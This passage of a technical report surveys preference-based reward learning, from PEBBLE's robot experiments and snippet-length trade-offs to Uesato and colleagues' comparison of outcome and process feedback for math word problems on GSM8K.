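2. **Choose queries.** The software picks pairs of snippets whose comparison should be informative.
3. **Learn the reward.** The teacher compares the pairs, and three reward models learn from the answers through the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. **Relabel.** The software recalculates the reward of every step in the replay buffer, the store of past experience.
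5. **Improve the policy.** An algorithm called soft actor-critic trains the policy on the relabelled experience. The robot then practises further, and the process returns to the second step.

Exploration addresses a problem at the start of training. An untrained robot moves at random, and a person who has to compare two clips of random twitching has little to go on. PEBBLE therefore starts by increasing state entropy, a measure of how widely the robot's states are spread out. Computing it exactly is impractical, so the robot receives a reward based on distance:

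$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert$$

Here s_t is the current state and s_t^k is its k-th nearest neighbour among the states in the buffer. The robot gets a reward of −2.3 if that neighbour is 0.1 units away, which means it has already been in similar states, and 0.7 if the neighbour is 2 units away. The robot ends up with a varied set of movements, and the teacher's first answers are more useful.

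To choose queries, Lee and colleagues mostly used entropy in a different sense, the uncertainty of a prediction. If the reward model gives two snippets equal chances of being preferred, the teacher's answer provides one bit of information. If it gives one of them a 95 per cent chance, the answer provides only about 0.29 bits on average. The software draws a large batch of pairs and sends the most uncertain ones to the teacher. This rule or the earlier one based on disagreement between reward models did better than random choice for the four-legged Quadruped, but made little difference for Walker and Cheetah.

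Soft actor-critic trains one network to act and another to estimate future reward, with a bonus for keeping actions varied. It can learn repeatedly from the same stored experience, so it needs less practice. However, it becomes unstable when the stored rewards are inconsistent, and relabelling them removes the inconsistency.

### How many comparisons PEBBLE needed

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their own version of the 2017 method, which used the policy-gradient algorithm PPO. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher, and Preference PPO received 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Preference PPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100.

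The PEBBLE experiments also included six tasks from Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE again matched soft actor-critic with the true reward, and did better than Preference PPO on every task. But the arm needed far more comparisons than the walking robots. The last column of the table gives the estimated time for a person to make the comparisons at four seconds each, the middle of the range in the 2017 study.

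| Tasks | Steps in each snippet | Scripted comparisons | Estimated human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | 50 | 400 to 1,400 | 27 to 93 minutes |
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 10 | 2,500 to 10,000 | 3 to 11 hours |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 10 | 25,000 to 50,000 | 28 to 56 hours |

The walking tasks would be practical with a real rater. Teaching the arm to open a drawer would take one person more than half a working week on the smaller feedback budget and well over a full week on the larger. The results show that the algorithm can learn such arm tasks from comparisons, but few people would want to spend that much time teaching them.

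Lee and colleagues tested which parts of PEBBLE mattered by adding them one by one on the Quadruped walking task, with 1,400 comparisons. Relabelling greatly improved performance. Adding exploration improved it further, as the robot learned with less practice and performed better by the end of training. Exploration also helped Preference PPO on Quadruped and Walker.

When the researchers gave the feedback themselves, they spent at most an hour on each behaviour. A cart learned to swing a pole from 50 comparisons, Hopper learned a backflip from another 50, and Quadruped learned to wave a front leg, which the researchers could choose, from 200. In a further test, Walker, trained on its built-in reward, had got top scores while walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

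PEBBLE used fifty comparisons to teach a backflip and the 2017 work used 900, but this doesn't establish that PEBBLE is eighteen times as efficient. The two groups used different versions of the simulated robot, and only the 2017 robot had to land upright and flip again. Neither group measured the quality of the backflips. In both cases the trainers knew the algorithm well and wanted it to succeed, so a newcomer might need more comparisons.

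### What PEBBLE shows about judging parts

The difference between PEBBLE and Preference PPO comes from exploration before feedback, the reuse of experience and, on some tasks, the choice of queries, rather than from snippets, which both methods used. PEBBLE needed less practice, but some of that reduction would appear even without human feedback, because its underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, generally needs less practice than PPO when both have the true reward. The evidence that PEBBLE needs less feedback is more convincing, because Lee and colleagues compared each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward, and only PEBBLE matched that algorithm's performance.

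An experiment to measure the benefit of judging parts would have to run PEBBLE twice with everything else unchanged, once with comparisons of snippets and once with comparisons or ratings of whole episodes. Lee and colleagues varied the length of the snippets and found that longer ones worked better than single steps, but they did not test whole episodes. Their study is good evidence that snippet feedback can take little human effort, but weak evidence that the agent needs less practice with it than with end-of-episode feedback. The theory of credit assignment gives some reason to expect this reduction in practice.

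### Fewer queries since 2021

Later methods have reduced the number of comparisons needed for robot arms. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which has one of the strongest results, changed both how queries are chosen and how the robot explores. It picks snippets in which the arm's positions are widely spread, then pairs snippets whose main directions of movement differ. During training, the robot also gets a bonus for visiting places that are common in the labelled data but that it has rarely visited. In PEBBLE, by contrast, early exploration does not depend on the teacher's preferences.

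Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-world tasks with a scripted teacher, using 250 comparisons for four tasks and 1,000 for the other two. They added it to PEBBLE and to MRN, a method that also checks whether the robot's estimates of future reward agree with the labels. The table gives the average success rates over the six tasks. M-RUNE, the best of the older methods, is MRN with a bonus for exploring where the reward models are uncertain.

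| Method | After 500,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| M-RUNE | 59% | 70% |
| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| MRN with SENIOR | 88% | 97% |

Every method had the same number of comparisons on a given task, so the table shows a saving in training steps. MRN with SENIOR did better after 500,000 steps than any older method did after a million. In a separate test on Door Lock, it reached nearly 100 per cent success with 250 comparisons, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

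PEBBLE scored low in the table because it received few comparisons. On Window Open, it had 250 and succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, whereas Lee and colleagues had given it at least 2,500 on a task of the same name. The snippets also differed in length (50 steps against 10), so progress cannot be measured reliably by comparing the two studies.

Ni and colleagues intended their choice of pairs to make comparisons easier for people, but they could not test this with their scripted teacher, because adding up rewards is equally easy for every pair. The improvement must therefore come from more informative pairs and better exploration, and any benefit to human raters would be additional. Reducing raters' mistakes could matter a lot, because success fell sharply when the researchers made 10 per cent of the answers wrong, both with their own choice of queries and with a rival method's.

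Another way to save queries is to learn about movement before asking for any preferences. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) does this with recorded data. On a task where Quadruped has to run, its method scored 575 with 2,000 preference pairs. The best of five earlier methods scored 457, even though those methods received the true reward for 10,000 steps. The robot learned from existing recordings, so the count of 2,000 pairs does not include the practice that produced those recordings.

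Query counts can also mislead when the queries differ in kind. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that good-or-bad ratings are quick to give but provide so little information that a robot needs more of them. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) used labels that name what is happening in a snippet or mark it as irrelevant. They gave 400 such labels in about twenty minutes, or about three seconds each. But the task was simple (a point moving around a circular room), and each snippet appeared as a still picture of the path, which is faster to judge than a video.

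### Tests with people and physical robots

In some recent studies, people other than the authors have judged the clips. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) asked five volunteers to train a simulated arm to open a window. Its method starts with a rough, prewritten reward and corrects it using people's comparisons. The volunteers answered 400 queries in total, twenty after every 10,000 steps. At four seconds per comparison, this would take less than half an hour. PEBBLE struggled with so little feedback, while the new method learned faster and succeeded more often. However, the screen showed each snippet's total reward above the video as a guide. The volunteers could rely on that number, so the test falls somewhere between one with a human teacher and one with a scripted teacher.

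Other studies need far fewer queries because they ask people about goals instead of training a movement from scratch. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants compared pairs of robot trajectories, with six queries per task. The method recovered their intended reward more consistently than two alternatives, and participants rated its pairs as easier to compare. In the user study of *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants answered ten queries per task, and some of them first read an explanation of the robot's uncertainty. Ten queries are feasible because the program starts with an informed guess about the reward and focuses on the missing part, such as how to behave around a laptop, while a reward model without such knowledge has much more to learn.

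One way to use physical robots in this research is to train a policy in a simulator and then copy it to a real machine. Ni and colleagues adjusted their simulator to match a real setup, retrained the policies in it and transferred the best one for each method to a UR5 robot arm. They repeated each task twenty times. PEBBLE's policy opened the door in 95 per cent of simulated attempts and 50 per cent of real ones, while the policy from MRN with SENIOR went from 100 to 85 per cent. For closing a box, PEBBLE's success rate fell from 50 to 10 per cent and that of MRN with SENIOR from 100 to 60. SENIOR kept its advantage on the real arm, but all the training took place in simulation, and Ni and colleagues mention no human raters in their report of the experiment.

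The other way is to train on the real machine, where practice is expensive. Here people usually take control when the robot goes wrong. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses these interventions to correct the robot's learning segment by segment. On five tasks with a real arm, including inserting a part and assembling an object, average training time was about 22 per cent shorter than with a leading method that also learned from interventions (63.0 minutes, down from 80.7). *OHP-RL* (2026) also treats interventions as signs of preference, and was tested on three tasks with a Franka arm.

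These results support the idea that information about parts of an episode is valuable on real robots. But an intervention gives the robot more information than a comparison, because the person shows it how to recover. It also requires more attention, because someone has to watch the robot and be ready to take over. The 22 per cent saving therefore can't be used to estimate the saving from clip comparisons. The first policies for these five tasks also relied on twenty human demonstrations each.

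### What changes when people replace the script

A scripted teacher always picks the snippet with the larger true total, but real people are less consistent. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from the group behind PEBBLE, therefore simulates teachers with human-like faults. *RIME* (2024) defines them. Suppose two snippets have true totals of 12 and 11.5. A perfect teacher, called the oracle, prefers the first. An "equal" teacher that ignores differences smaller than 1 calls it a tie. A "skip" teacher refuses to answer if both totals are too low. A "myopic" teacher gives more weight to the end of each snippet, and a "mistake" teacher reverses the correct answer with a fixed probability.

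Simulated faults like these are still used. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) gave each simulated user a different set of priorities and applied one of five kinds of fault, chosen at random, to every label. *PAWS* (2026), which also learns from segments, ran all its experiments in simulation. Simulated teachers start from a reward formula, which may differ from what a person is judging.

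In a maze example from *Preference Transformer* (2023), human raters saw which way a simulated ant was heading and preferred the snippet in which it was going the right way. The scripted teacher did not account for direction and gave the wrong label. On some easier tasks, such as walking, older methods did better with scripted labels than with human ones, so testing with scripts alone could make a method look better than it would be in use. But in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the compared methods did much worse with scripted labels than with human labels.

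Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made the largest of these comparisons in *Uni-RLHF*. About a hundred paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning compared snippets from recorded data. The researchers then trained policies on the recordings with human labels, scripted labels or the true reward. The table shows some of the results. For the walking robots, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. Breakout figures are game scores, and those for the left turn are success rates. IQL, TD3BC and CQL are algorithms for learning from recordings.

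| Task and algorithm | Reward model | True reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, IQL | simple network | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Walking robots, TD3BC | simple network | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| Walking robots, TD3BC | transformer | 76.5 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Breakout (video game), CQL | image network | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Left turn at a junction, IQL | not specified | 53% | 52% | 70% |

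With IQL, human and scripted labels gave almost the same results for the walking robots. With TD3BC and a simple reward model, human labels did far worse than scripted ones, but with a transformer as the reward model they did better. A transformer can take earlier events in a snippet into account and weight some moments more than others, which Yuan and colleagues suggest is closer to how people judge. If so, human labels seem worse partly because the simple reward model is built on the assumption that people add up rewards as a script does.

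Human labels beat scripted ones on all five Atari games, including Qbert, where the 2017 program had failed to pass the first level with human feedback. On the left turn, they also beat the true reward, which engineers had carefully designed to balance eight factors, including several penalties. These results are averages over only three runs. The study shows that ordinary people's labels can be good enough to learn from, but because the policies learned from fixed recordings, it does not measure how much practice a robot would need to learn by trial and error.

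The rate at which human labels disagree with scripted ones does not by itself predict how much performance will fall, because the disagreements may not be errors. Hussonnois and colleagues found that their own labels differed from simulated ones 30 per cent of the time, yet the robot learned similar skills from both. One reason the labels differed was that a person might accept a path that ended just outside the target area, while the script applied a strict boundary. By contrast, the wrong answers that Ni and colleagues added contradicted the goal against which they measured success.

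Scripts also leave out problems that arise with real raters. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues) lists fatigue, distraction, delays, misunderstandings and disagreements between raters. In the 2017 experiments, Hopper's progress became irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. Researchers who label clips for their own robots may also be more motivated than paid workers, which is another reason to be cautious about the backflip learned from fifty queries.

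Better instructions can reduce some of these problems. For the left-turn task, Yuan and colleagues compared workers' labels with those of experts under three conditions. Accuracy rose when workers saw five examples with explanations as well as the written task. It rose again, to 98 per cent agreement, when the researchers also discarded the labels of workers who did badly on test questions. Experts first had to prepare the examples and answer the test questions, and the number of queries does not include that time.

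## How long should a snippet be?

The snippets in these robot experiments were mostly ten to fifty steps long, or a second or two of video. Shorter snippets would locate mistakes more precisely, but when the number of labels was the same, robots that learned from longer snippets ended up performing better. The best length depends on how much people can tell from a snippet and how long they take to judge it.

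### Single steps compared with clips

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE in ten runs on the Quadruped walking task and found that it learned better from longer snippets than from single steps. They suggest that longer snippets provide more context. But their scripted teacher did not need context to judge correctly, so the benefit must come from what the reward model learns from each label. A comparison of two 50-step snippets covers 100 steps of behaviour, instead of the two covered by a comparison of single steps.

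Christiano and colleagues had found much the same in 2017, when they replaced clips with single video frames on the robot tasks. They would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results. They did not try single frames on the Atari games, where the reward model needs several frames at once, but clips had another advantage there. When points are rare, two pieces of play often both score zero, and a scripted teacher labels them equal. A clip is more likely than a single frame to contain a point, so ties never made up a large majority of the labels.

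Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, tested three snippet lengths with a method that learns a separate reward model for each of several teachers. They used the Cheetah runner and two scripted teachers, one favouring speed and the other saving energy. Each teacher answered 300 queries about snippets of 1, 35 or 50 steps. The robot learned faster at first with the two shorter lengths, but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps of practice. With 50-step snippets, it eventually surpassed those results and kept improving.

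The early lead of short snippets fits the argument about credit assignment. But 300 comparisons of single steps cover only 600 steps of behaviour, while 300 comparisons of 50-step snippets cover 30,000, so the reward model trained on single steps may have had too few examples. Length also mattered more than the choice of queries. In a separate test, selecting the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain brought only a modest gain.

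These tests held the number of labels fixed, but not the human time. A person would have to answer 15,000 single-step queries to watch as much behaviour as in 300 queries with 50-step snippets.

### How long people take to answer

Christiano and colleagues also found that with very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on, so comparing two short clips took hardly longer than comparing two still frames. With longer clips, the time rose roughly in proportion to length. Longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which comparison time was proportional to length.

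To see why this rule makes sense, suppose a rater needs three seconds to compare two clips of up to one second each, and six seconds to compare two clips of two seconds each.

- In an hour, the rater can compare 1,200 pairs of half-second clips or 1,200 pairs of one-second clips. The one-second clips are better, because each comparison is more informative and takes no longer.
- The rater can compare only 600 pairs of two-second clips. They show the same total amount of behaviour as the 1,200 pairs of one-second clips, but longer clips are less helpful per frame, so the one-second clips win again.

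The turning point depends on the task. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were often easier to compare in Atari games, where a single frame gives little context. In a small test, Adikari and colleagues acted as teachers themselves, and each compared 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under half an hour, or less than nine seconds per pair. Comparisons in the 2017 study took three to five seconds each.

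### The trade-off when viewing time is limited

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) analyse the effect of snippet length when the total amount of behaviour a rater watches is fixed. Their method adjusts the policy directly from comparisons of snippets, without a reward model. They assume that a rater judges a snippet by the rewards in it plus a guess at the rewards the robot will get afterwards if it keeps behaving the same way. The guess can be wrong by up to ν.

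If the rater watches N steps in total and each comparison shows two snippets of L steps, there are N/2L comparisons. Assmus and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good a policy is from these snippets is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\,\nu$$

where γ is the discount factor and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The part with the square root is sampling error, which grows with L because longer snippets leave fewer of them to average over. The part with ν is guessing error. It shrinks as L grows, because the guess then concerns a more distant future, which counts for less.

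The table shows the formula's results for γ = 0.9, N = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and ν = 2. With this discount factor, the maximum return is 10.

| Steps per snippet | Comparisons | Sampling error | Guessing error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.43 | 1.31 | 1.74 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 25 | 200 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 100 | 1.36 | 0.01 | 1.37 |
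| 100 | 50 | 1.92 | 0.00 | 1.92 |

The best length here is about 23 steps. It falls to about 15 with a quarter as much viewing and rises to about 32 with four times as much. More viewing reduces the sampling error, so the rater can use longer snippets, which require less guessing.

The best snippet length for a real person may be greater than the formula gives, because the formula leaves out two effects. A rater who has seen more of the robot's behaviour can probably predict better what follows, but the formula uses the same ν for every length. It also measures the rater's effort in steps watched, although people need some time to understand even the shortest clip.

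Assmus and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000-step episodes of Half-Cheetah. They tried snippets of 5 to 40 steps with six different viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. The best length rose steadily with the budget, as the formula predicts.

They also compared snippets with whole episodes. On three simulated robots, every method ran ten episodes before each policy update. Their method and two of its three rivals, which compared whole episodes, also showed the rater the same total number of steps. With the longest episodes, at least one of the three snippet lengths they tried (5, 20 and 50 steps) beat all the rivals on every robot. This is more direct evidence that using snippets can improve learning from the same number of episodes, although the algorithms also differed in other ways.

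But the simulated rater's "guess" about the future used the rewards that the robot went on to earn in the recorded episode, which a person who saw only five steps would not know. The method also used many labels, because the simulated rater answered 50 times for each pair to show how strong the preference was. With 20-step snippets and 1,000-step episodes, it used about 11 million answers over the 100 updates, compared with about 225,000 for the two whole-episode methods with the same viewing budget. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain.

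The snippet length can change during training. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting trainers choose the length they find comfortable, or having the program adjust it based on how detailed the feedback needs to be.

### What a rater judges in a clip

The total reward in a clip, on which the Bradley–Terry model bases its predictions, is called the clip's partial return. It ignores everything that happens after the clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the robot's choices were instead. They measure this by regret, which here covers one clip instead of a whole training run: it is the reward lost compared with the best possible choices. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip σ is

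$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^{*}(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_{t} r_t+V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where V* is the most that the robot could still earn from a given state. A clip in which every choice was the best one has a regret of zero.

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal and moves one metre per step. At each step, it loses points equal to its distance from the goal in metres. Starting 5 metres away, it loses at least 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 points. The table shows four clips of three steps each. The fourth column adds the reward the robot would get after the clip if it went straight to the goal.

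| Clip | Distances, then final position | Partial return | With what follows | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: approaches the goal | 5, 4, 3, then 2 | −12 | −15 | 0 |
| B: moves away from it | 3, 4, 5, then 6 | −12 | −33 | 27 |
| C: hesitates near it | 2, 3, 2, then 1 | −7 | −8 | 5 |
| D: approaches from afar | 10, 9, 8, then 7 | −27 | −55 | 0 |

Clips A and B have the same average distance and therefore the same partial return, so a rater who judged by partial return would choose between them at random. Most people would prefer A, because the robot is heading for the goal. A rater who judged by regret would also prefer A, as would one who added the reward after the clip to the partial return, which is close to the rule in *SP3O*. Assmus and colleagues use a similar example of a robot near its goal to argue against partial return.

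The rules disagree in a different way on clips C and D. The robot in C started close to the goal and wasted two steps, while the robot in D started far away and did everything right. Only the regret rule ranks D higher. A rater who wants to reward good decisions should choose D, but one who looks at how well things are going may choose C.

Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a simple grid world and found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. Reward models that assumed regret also led to policies closer to what people wanted. However, to judge by regret, a rater must be able to tell good choices from bad ones, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. Assmus and colleagues make the same objection. Under their rule, the rater only has to judge how well the robot will do if it continues as it is, which is partly visible in the clip.

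The disagreement between partial return and regret matters more for shorter clips, because more of the consequences fall outside them. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In a second clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return rates the first clip higher, because the car has not yet hit anything. A slightly longer clip would include the crash and reverse the result. If two clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and actions have predictable results, partial return and regret always agree.

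Partial return can also leave the true goal ambiguous. Suppose a robot loses 1 point at every step until it arrives. A reward model that adds 2 to every step would still rank equally long snippets the same way, but the robot would now gain 1 point per step and do best by never arriving. Snippets in which the robot finishes early can reveal the mistake, because they contain fewer steps. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a 2025 paper on steering people towards one of these rules, used snippets of three actions. In 72 of its 500 pairs, one snippet ended early, and the paper describes such snippets as essential for learning from partial return in that task. Knox and colleagues also proved that partial return may fail to identify the right reward if each snippet has only one step, however many comparisons people make.

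### Where to cut written reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the smallest unit of feedback on its reasoning is a token. In the boat problem, the mistake in line 6 was to write that every 10 feet bring in 0.2 litres. The token "0.2" would be correct in a line about one foot, so the mistake appears only when the whole line is read. A judgement of a whole paragraph would not show which line was wrong.

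Lines worked well as units for Uesato and colleagues because their model wrote short solutions with one calculation per line. Newer reasoning models can write thousands of tokens, with false starts and revisions. *TRACES* (2026) finds no agreement on what counts as a step in such text. It notes that a single step in mathematics often takes several sentences, so splitting the text at every full stop can produce pieces that are too small. Another approach is to make the model mark its own steps, but this adds text and can cause mistakes.

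Most recent work on this question uses automatic scores instead of human labels. *ETR* (2026) rewards a model according to how its uncertainty changes as it reasons. Splitting the text at blank lines worked better than treating each token separately. The uncertainty of individual tokens mostly reflected word choice, and training on it led the model to skip necessary steps. Working token by token can also take too much computation. *RREDCoT* (2026), which divides the credit for a result among parts of the reasoning, would need thousands of evaluations per solution to do so for each token.

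A program can also cut where the reasoning might take a different direction. Some methods cut at words such as "wait" or "but". Others use entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. *PRPO* (2026) cuts where entropy is highest, with a minimum distance between cuts, and scores each piece with a reward model for reasoning steps. But entropy can be high even when the choice of word doesn't affect the reasoning, as with "so" and "therefore", whereas a choice between "multiply" and "divide" changes the rest of the solution. *TRACES* adds that cuts based on entropy often fall between equations that belong to the same step.

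*RREDCoT* combines the two approaches. It first cuts at simple markers such as line breaks, then repeatedly joins the neighbouring pieces with the lowest combined entropy until it reaches the target number of pieces. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts after a roughly fixed number of tokens, regardless of meaning. This is simple and works for any text, but a cut can fall in the middle of a calculation, which would make the pieces awkward for a person to judge.

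Dividing an episode at sensible points does not guarantee useful feedback. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried dividing reasoning into steps by sentences, line breaks and explicit step markers, and tried several ways of scoring the steps. None of them helped across three model sizes and two problem sets. The paper attributes this mainly to the difficulty of scoring the steps, since a score that made sense for linear algebra did not suit logical inference.

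Assmus and colleagues compared sentences with whole texts on a different task, making a language model's writing less toxic. A program scored toxicity and picked the less toxic text in each pair. Comparing sentences worked about as well as the closest whole-text method for texts of up to 64 tokens. With texts of 128 and 256 tokens, training on sentences reduced toxicity faster than it had with shorter texts, while the whole-text methods became slower. Both approaches used about the same amount of text in their comparisons. But a sentence can be toxic on its own, whereas many mistakes in reasoning depend on what came before. For example, line 7 of the boat solution gives the leak as 0.2 litres per second, and a reader can't tell that this is wrong without reading the problem.

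## What did Uesato et al. find in mathematics?

Uesato and colleagues used several methods to train a language model to solve math word problems, some based on final answers and others on the steps. Their study directly compares feedback on steps with end-of-episode labels, which the 2017 and 2021 robot studies do not. Models that learned from final answers alone solved almost as many problems as those that learned from the steps, but more of their right answers came from wrong steps.

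### The problems and the two error rates

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school math problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and comes with a human-written solution. Uesato and colleagues used 7,118 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. All their models started from the same language model, which had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

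Uesato et al. measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems with a wrong final answer. Every answer in GSM8K is a whole number, so a program can check it. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. A program could not check this reliably, so annotators read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten models.

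In one of these solutions, the model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated that he uses six a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" before multiplying 6 by 2 to get the right answer, 12. This solution counts towards trace error but not final-answer error.

Trace error leaves out solutions with wrong final answers because they are easy to catch. A tutoring program with an answer key could discard them all, but it would still show students the explanation about two days in a day because its final answer is correct.

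### Learning from answers or from steps

The method that relied most on outcomes started with five worked examples in the model's prompt. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem and was then trained on the ones with the right final answer. The five examples were the only human reasoning the method used.

Supervised fine-tuning, the method that relied most on process, trains the model to reproduce the human-written solutions word by word. Uesato and colleagues count this as process feedback because it covers every step. This report calls it imitation because the people who wrote the solutions were demonstrating steps rather than judging them.

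Judgements of steps came from a separate annotation project. Annotators looked at three solutions per problem from the imitation-trained model and marked the first major mistake in each, as in the boat problem above. To make the most of a limited budget, the researchers chose only problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong. To qualify as annotators, candidates had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, and 21 out of 91 passed.

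The researchers then discarded the work of four annotators who often disagreed with others, along with problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous. This left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels, about six per solution. At first, annotators also had to write a corrected version of the wrong step, but the researchers dropped this task because they found it hard to explain precisely. For example, some annotators stayed too close to the reference solution when the model had taken a different but valid approach.

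Annotators who mark only the first mistake don't have to decide whether the lines after it are correct, which can be difficult. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same rule, gives the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3. The later algebra may be valid but uses the wrong value, so annotators could reasonably disagree about whether it is correct.

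The rule of labelling every step after the first mistake as incorrect works less well for newer reasoning models, which often notice a mistake and go back. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced how such models use each step in competition mathematics and science questions. Only 14.4 per cent of wrong steps led to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6 per cent played no part in the final answer, and the remaining 6 per cent contributed to an answer that was still right. A language model judged the steps, so these figures are approximate. But if most wrong steps are harmless, the rule would penalise a lot of good reasoning.

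### Two kinds of reward model

The two kinds of reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained both give a score after every step, but they differ in their training labels:

- An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final answers. If the final answer is right, every step of the solution gets the label "correct". If it is wrong, every step gets the label "incorrect".
- A process reward model (PRM) learns from the annotators' marks. A step gets the label "correct" if there has been no major mistake so far.

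The final answer in the boat problem was right, so an ORM would learn to label all ten steps correct, including the five that a PRM would learn to label incorrect. An ORM's score therefore estimates the chance that a solution will end in the right answer, while a PRM's score estimates the chance that the steps so far are correct.

The two reward models also had very different amounts of training data. A program can label any number of solutions by comparing their answers with the answer key, so the ORM could learn from 96 solutions to each training problem, or roughly 680,000 in total. The PRM had only the 1,560 annotated solutions, so the researchers made it by slightly adjusting the finished ORM instead of training a new model from scratch.

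At test time, the software chose one of 96 solutions to each problem. Without a reward model, it picked the most common answer (a majority vote). With a reward model, it added up the scores of all the solutions that gave the same answer, picked the answer with the highest total, and showed the best-scoring solution with that answer. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and two give 18, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The software would pick 12 by majority vote, but 18 with the reward model, because the scores for 18 add up to 1.5 and those for 12 to 0.7.

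### Three kinds of expert iteration

For reinforcement learning, Uesato and colleagues used expert iteration, which alternates between searching for good solutions and training the model to imitate them. They compared three ways of searching:

1. In final-answer RL, the model writes 96 solutions to a problem, and the software keeps solutions with the right answer.
2. In ORM-RL, the model also writes 96 solutions, and the software keeps the one with the highest ORM score.
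3. In PRM-RL, the model writes 96 versions of the next line. The software keeps the line with the highest PRM score, and the model continues from there until it reaches an answer or has written 15 lines.

PRM-RL treats each step as a separate episode. The PRM scores a step as soon as the model writes it, and nothing later changes the score. This removes the credit assignment problem if the PRM is accurate.

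For a six-line solution, PRM-RL has the model write 6 × 96 = 576 candidate lines, as many as in 96 complete solutions, so it does not reduce the amount of text the model writes. When the researchers searched line by line at test time, final-answer error rose by about 1 percentage point with the PRM and 3 points with the ORM. Often all 96 versions of a line contained the same mistake, whereas complete solutions varied more because their earlier lines differed.

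### Similar answers, different reasoning

The table shows the main results. Two annotators checked each solution for trace error. A solution counts as faulty in the lower bracketed figure only if both annotators found a mistake, and in the higher figure if either did.

| Training | How the software chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then final-answer RL | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
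| Imitation | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Five examples, then final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Five examples, then ORM-RL | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then ORM-RL | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then PRM-RL | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Learning from answers and learning from human-written steps led to similar final-answer error. The gap was 1.2 percentage points (about 16 of the 1,319 test problems) with a majority vote and 1.8 points (about 24 problems) with an ORM. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

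The gap in trace error was much larger. With a majority vote, about 40 of 200 right-answer solutions contained a wrong step after final-answer RL, compared with about 23 after imitation. With an ORM, the numbers were about 25 and 9. Together, the two error rates imply that, with an ORM, the model solved about 73 per cent of all test problems with a right answer and no wrong steps after final-answer RL, and about 81 per cent after imitation.

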